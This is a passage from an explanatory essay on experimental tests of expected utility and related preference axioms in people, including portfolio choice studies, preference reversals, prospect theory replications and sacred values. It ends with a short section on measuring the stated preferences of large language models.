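| One that respects the known probabilities and treats the two unknown accounts alike | 1 person | 68.2% | 38.3% |
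| One that treats all three accounts as equally likely | Nobody | 44.8% | 22.1% |
| Expected utility, with all three equally likely | Nobody | 28.6% | 14.3% |

The perfect scores matter least, because one careless click in 50 rounds can prevent one. Most participants in the laboratory and panel experiments in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2019) failed the exact tests too. But there is no natural cut-off for a good enough score. The economist Hal Varian suggested 0.95, and by that standard only one person in seven fits expected utility.

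The averages combine people who chose very differently. One participant spent about the same amount on each account every time, which is what maximising expected utility requires if utility is the logarithm of the payout. That person scored 0.991 for expected utility. Another bought nearly equal numbers of tokens in the two accounts with unknown chances, so it hardly mattered which of them paid. This person scored 0.928 on the second demand but only 0.660 for expected utility.

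The second participant was apparently avoiding unknown probabilities, a tendency Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Dembo and colleagues tried a model that can give extra weight to whichever of the two unknown accounts would pay less. The best-fitting extra weight was small on average. When they used whichever suited each person better, this model or the third demand in the table, the share scoring above 0.9 rose from 28.6 to 50.0 per cent.

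In a companion study, *Ever Since Allais*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2025) told 168 students that each account had a one-in-three chance of paying out. The choices of 27 students fitted some utility function perfectly, but again no student's choices fitted expected utility perfectly. On the expected utility test, 16.1 per cent scored above 0.95, close to the 14.3 per cent in the other experiment, so not knowing the probabilities did not make people noticeably worse at maximising expected utility.

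In the companion study, students' average score was 0.875 for a utility function that respects dominance and 0.852 for expected utility. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score therefore appeared before the independence axiom was tested. Buchak's risk-weighted theory gives up independence but keeps dominance, so it could improve on expected utility's average score by at most 0.023.

This is strong evidence that independence was not these students' main difficulty, but the result may not hold for every kind of gamble. All the probabilities were one in three, whereas Dembo and colleagues note that the Allais pattern tends to appear with small probabilities or large hypothetical prizes.

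### How would random choosers score?

Choi and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices between two equally likely accounts and tested whether any utility function fitted each person's choices. The adults' consistency scores averaged 0.881, and nearly 23 per cent made no contradictory choices. Someone who chose at random would also avoid some contradictions, so Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 random choosers for comparison. These averaged 0.659, and about 5 per cent of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the adults. The adults therefore did far better than chance on the weakest demand, that some utility function fits their choices.

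The comparison with random choice is less favourable to expected utility. The companion study simulated choosers who picked at random but never violated dominance. Just over 20 per cent of them scored above 0.9 for expected utility, not far below the 28.6 per cent of real people in the 2026 study. With only two accounts, more than 80 per cent of the simulated choosers scored above 0.9, so a high score in a two-account experiment is weak evidence for expected utility.

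But the comparison is unfair to the real people, who often violated dominance, which lowered their scores before expected utility was even tested. Dembo and colleagues compared students with simulated choosers who had similar dominance scores, and found that adding expected utility to the test lowered the students' scores less. The students' choices were therefore closer to expected utility than dominance and chance alone would explain.

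A defender of utility functions can attribute much of the remaining shortfall to error. The Dutch study gives this some support. Households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more wealth on average, even after allowing for income, education and other differences, so the score may partly measure skill at making decisions. However, Choi and colleagues also list causes other than error, such as simple rules of thumb and reference points that move between choices.

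General consistency may also be partly separate from closeness to expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures distance from expected utility in another way and, according to Dembo and colleagues, found that people with higher efficiency scores were not necessarily closer to expected utility.

### When the ranking depends on the question

Participants in the portfolio experiments express their preferences in the same way every time. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that people's rankings can reverse when the question changes. They paired bets that offered a high chance of a small prize with bets that offered a low chance of a large one. Students chose one bet from each pair and later put a price on each bet separately. Of 173 students, 127 gave the riskier bet the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safer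 one.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result in 1979. One of their pairs was:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Otherwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | Lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | Lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

Suppose someone chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at $3.75 and the long shot at $5. If those prices are accurate, she finds the long shot as good as $5 and the safer bet as good as $3.75. Since $5 is better than $3.75, she should prefer the long shot, but she prefers the safer bet, so her preferences form a circle.

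Preference reversals were more common with real stakes, although Grether and Plott had suspected that people were careless because nothing was at stake. When people chose the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher about 56 per cent of the time without real stakes and about 70 per cent with them. Random error is not a good explanation either, since the opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but pricing the safer bet higher, was much rarer.

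A better defence of utility functions is that the pricing method may be unreliable. To encourage honest answers, experimenters often draw a random offer and buy the bet if the offer is at least the stated price. Economists pointed out in the 1980s that stating an honest price is guaranteed to be best only for someone who satisfies the independence axiom. A person with complete and transitive preferences who violates independence might therefore state misleading prices.

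In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this without using that pricing method. They added a sum of cash between the two stated prices, such as $4.50 in our example, and had people choose between the cash and each bet. Someone with circular preferences would take the long shot over $4.50, and $4.50 over the safer bet. Someone who had only overpriced the long shot would take $4.50 over the long shot. Only about a tenth of the reversals were circular, while about two thirds came from overpricing the long shot alone. People probably give the $16 prize more weight when they are thinking of an amount of money.

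This result supports transitivity for most direct choices, but not the idea that people have one ranking that we can find by asking any sensible question. It also casts doubt on measuring utility by asking people for prices. Practice seems to make prices and choices more consistent, however. James Cox and Grether reported in 1996 that after five rounds of auctions, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices.

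### Prospect theory in nineteen countries

The wording of a choice can matter as much as the kind of answer requested. In their 1979 paper on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine having received 1,000 Israeli pounds, then to choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. In this group, 84 per cent took the certain 500. A second group imagined having received 2,000 and chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In that group, 69 per cent gambled.

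Both groups chose between ending up with 1,500 for certain and an even chance of ending up with 1,000 or 2,000. If only the final amount matters, it is hard to see why the majority choice should differ between the groups. But different people answered the two questions, so the percentages do not show how many individuals would contradict themselves.

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and asked everyone every question. They replicated the original result for 94 per cent of the questions and for 12 of the 13 contrasts the theory predicts between questions, though some effects were weaker than before. The patterns therefore extend beyond the original samples.

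The choices were hypothetical, so people may have answered without much thought. A defender of expected utility could also argue that a loss feels different from a missed gain and that this feeling is part of the outcome. Prospect theory also grades outcomes, so the replication is much stronger evidence against expected utility over final amounts of money than against graded preferences.

### Options that people decline to rank

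Most experiments force people to choose, so they cannot distinguish someone who has no ranking from someone who is indifferent. In 2019 Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl let participants choose a bet with unknown chances of winning, choose a bet with known chances, or have a random device pick one for them. Cettolin and Riedl varied the known chance of winning.

Someone who maximises expected utility should be indifferent between the two bets at one known probability of winning at most. Below that probability she should take the bet with unknown odds, and above it the bet with known odds. Many participants instead left the decision to chance over a range of known probabilities. This resembles the small-improvement argument, because making one bet slightly better did not lead them to choose it outright.

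The best alternative explanation is that some people like to randomise. If the chances of winning one bet are unknown, tossing a coin to choose between the two bets makes the outcome depend less on those chances. A person could strictly prefer the toss to either bet and still have complete preferences, but they would not be maximising expected utility.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti asked more directly, by having people rank gambles and allowing them to leave pairs unranked. They estimated each person's preferences from the rankings and based the payments on those estimates, which gave people a reason to answer truthfully. About 40 per cent of participants left at least one pair unranked, but did so infrequently. The rate was similar whether or not the probabilities were known, which suggests that the gaps came more from people's uncertainty about what they wanted than from uncertainty about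 what would happen.

Forcing people to choose produced more inconsistencies and reversals, as we would expect if people with gaps in their preferences pick arbitrarily when they have to. A defender of completeness can reply that "I can't rank these" may only mean that further thought isn't worth the trouble. That is plausible for small sums of money, and the gaps were infrequent enough to suggest that completeness is a fair approximation there. But gambles for money are among the easiest things to compare, so we can learn little from the experiment about choices between careers.

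Dembo and colleagues also see possible signs of incomplete preferences in the portfolio data. With three accounts, a person whose preferences are complete but circular could produce longer chains of contradictions without contradicting herself on any pair of bundles. In both experiments, everyone who made contradictory choices contradicted themselves on at least one pair. Dembo and colleagues conclude that incompleteness is part of the explanation. This evidence is weaker than Nielsen and Rigotti's, because someone with complete preferences who sometimes clicked in the wrong place would also contradict herself on pairs.

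### Refusing to put a price on a value

Some people can rank two options but object to being asked to do so. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred if a community treats it as beyond comparison with ordinary values such as money. In 2000 Tetlock and colleagues described a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In another version, the administrator could save only one of two boys.

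Participants judged the administrator harshly for choosing the money. They also thought less of him when he saved the boy after long deliberation than when he did so at once. But when he had to choose between two boys, they thought better of him for taking his time. Apparently they objected to his weighing a life against money, not just to the result.

This fits Raz's account of the person who is indignant at being offered money to leave a spouse. But participants were judging someone else's decision, so the result is not evidence that people have lexicographic preferences.

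Other experiments suggest that many such refusals are less absolute than they sound. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people who said a value must never be traded often gave up that claim after looking for counterexamples. Participants were also willing to make trades when the harm was small and improbable. The best defence of the utility model is therefore that the question is often badly posed, and the answer "no amount of money" is a poor guide to people's preferences. A person might also care a great deal about being someone who does not haggle over lives. A utility function can include that value, provided the interpreter doesn't simply add one like it after every refusal.

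### Tests on language models

Researchers have given similar tests to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. In 2023, Yiting Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a series of budget problems. It scored higher for consistency than human participants did, but its scores changed when the researchers worded the problems differently.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues looked at a much wider range of outcomes in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they preferred, and reversed the order of the options to check for a bias towards whichever came first. They then fitted a utility function under which a model usually, but not always, picks the outcome with the higher utility. More capable models' answers fitted such a function better and contained fewer circular preferences. They also tested whether the utility of a lottery matched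 the average utility of its outcomes, and found a closer match in more capable models.

These results show that the more capable models' stated preferences had a good deal of structure, but not that they were complete, because the questions required an answer. If a model always picked whichever option came first in some pair, averaging over both orders would make it look indifferent even if it had no ranking of the two.

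Mazeika and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. In 2025, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the forced choice behind this finding. When they let the model give a neutral answer, it mostly declined to favour either side. The apparent exchange rate between lives therefore depended heavily on how the question was asked, as do the prices people put on bets.

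A defender of the utility model could answer that a neutral reply may be a habit learned in training, and that only a forced choice reveals the preference behind it. Stated answers cannot settle this, so a better test would give a model real tasks in which it had to give up some of one outcome to get more of another, and check whether its actions fit the utilities estimated from its answers.
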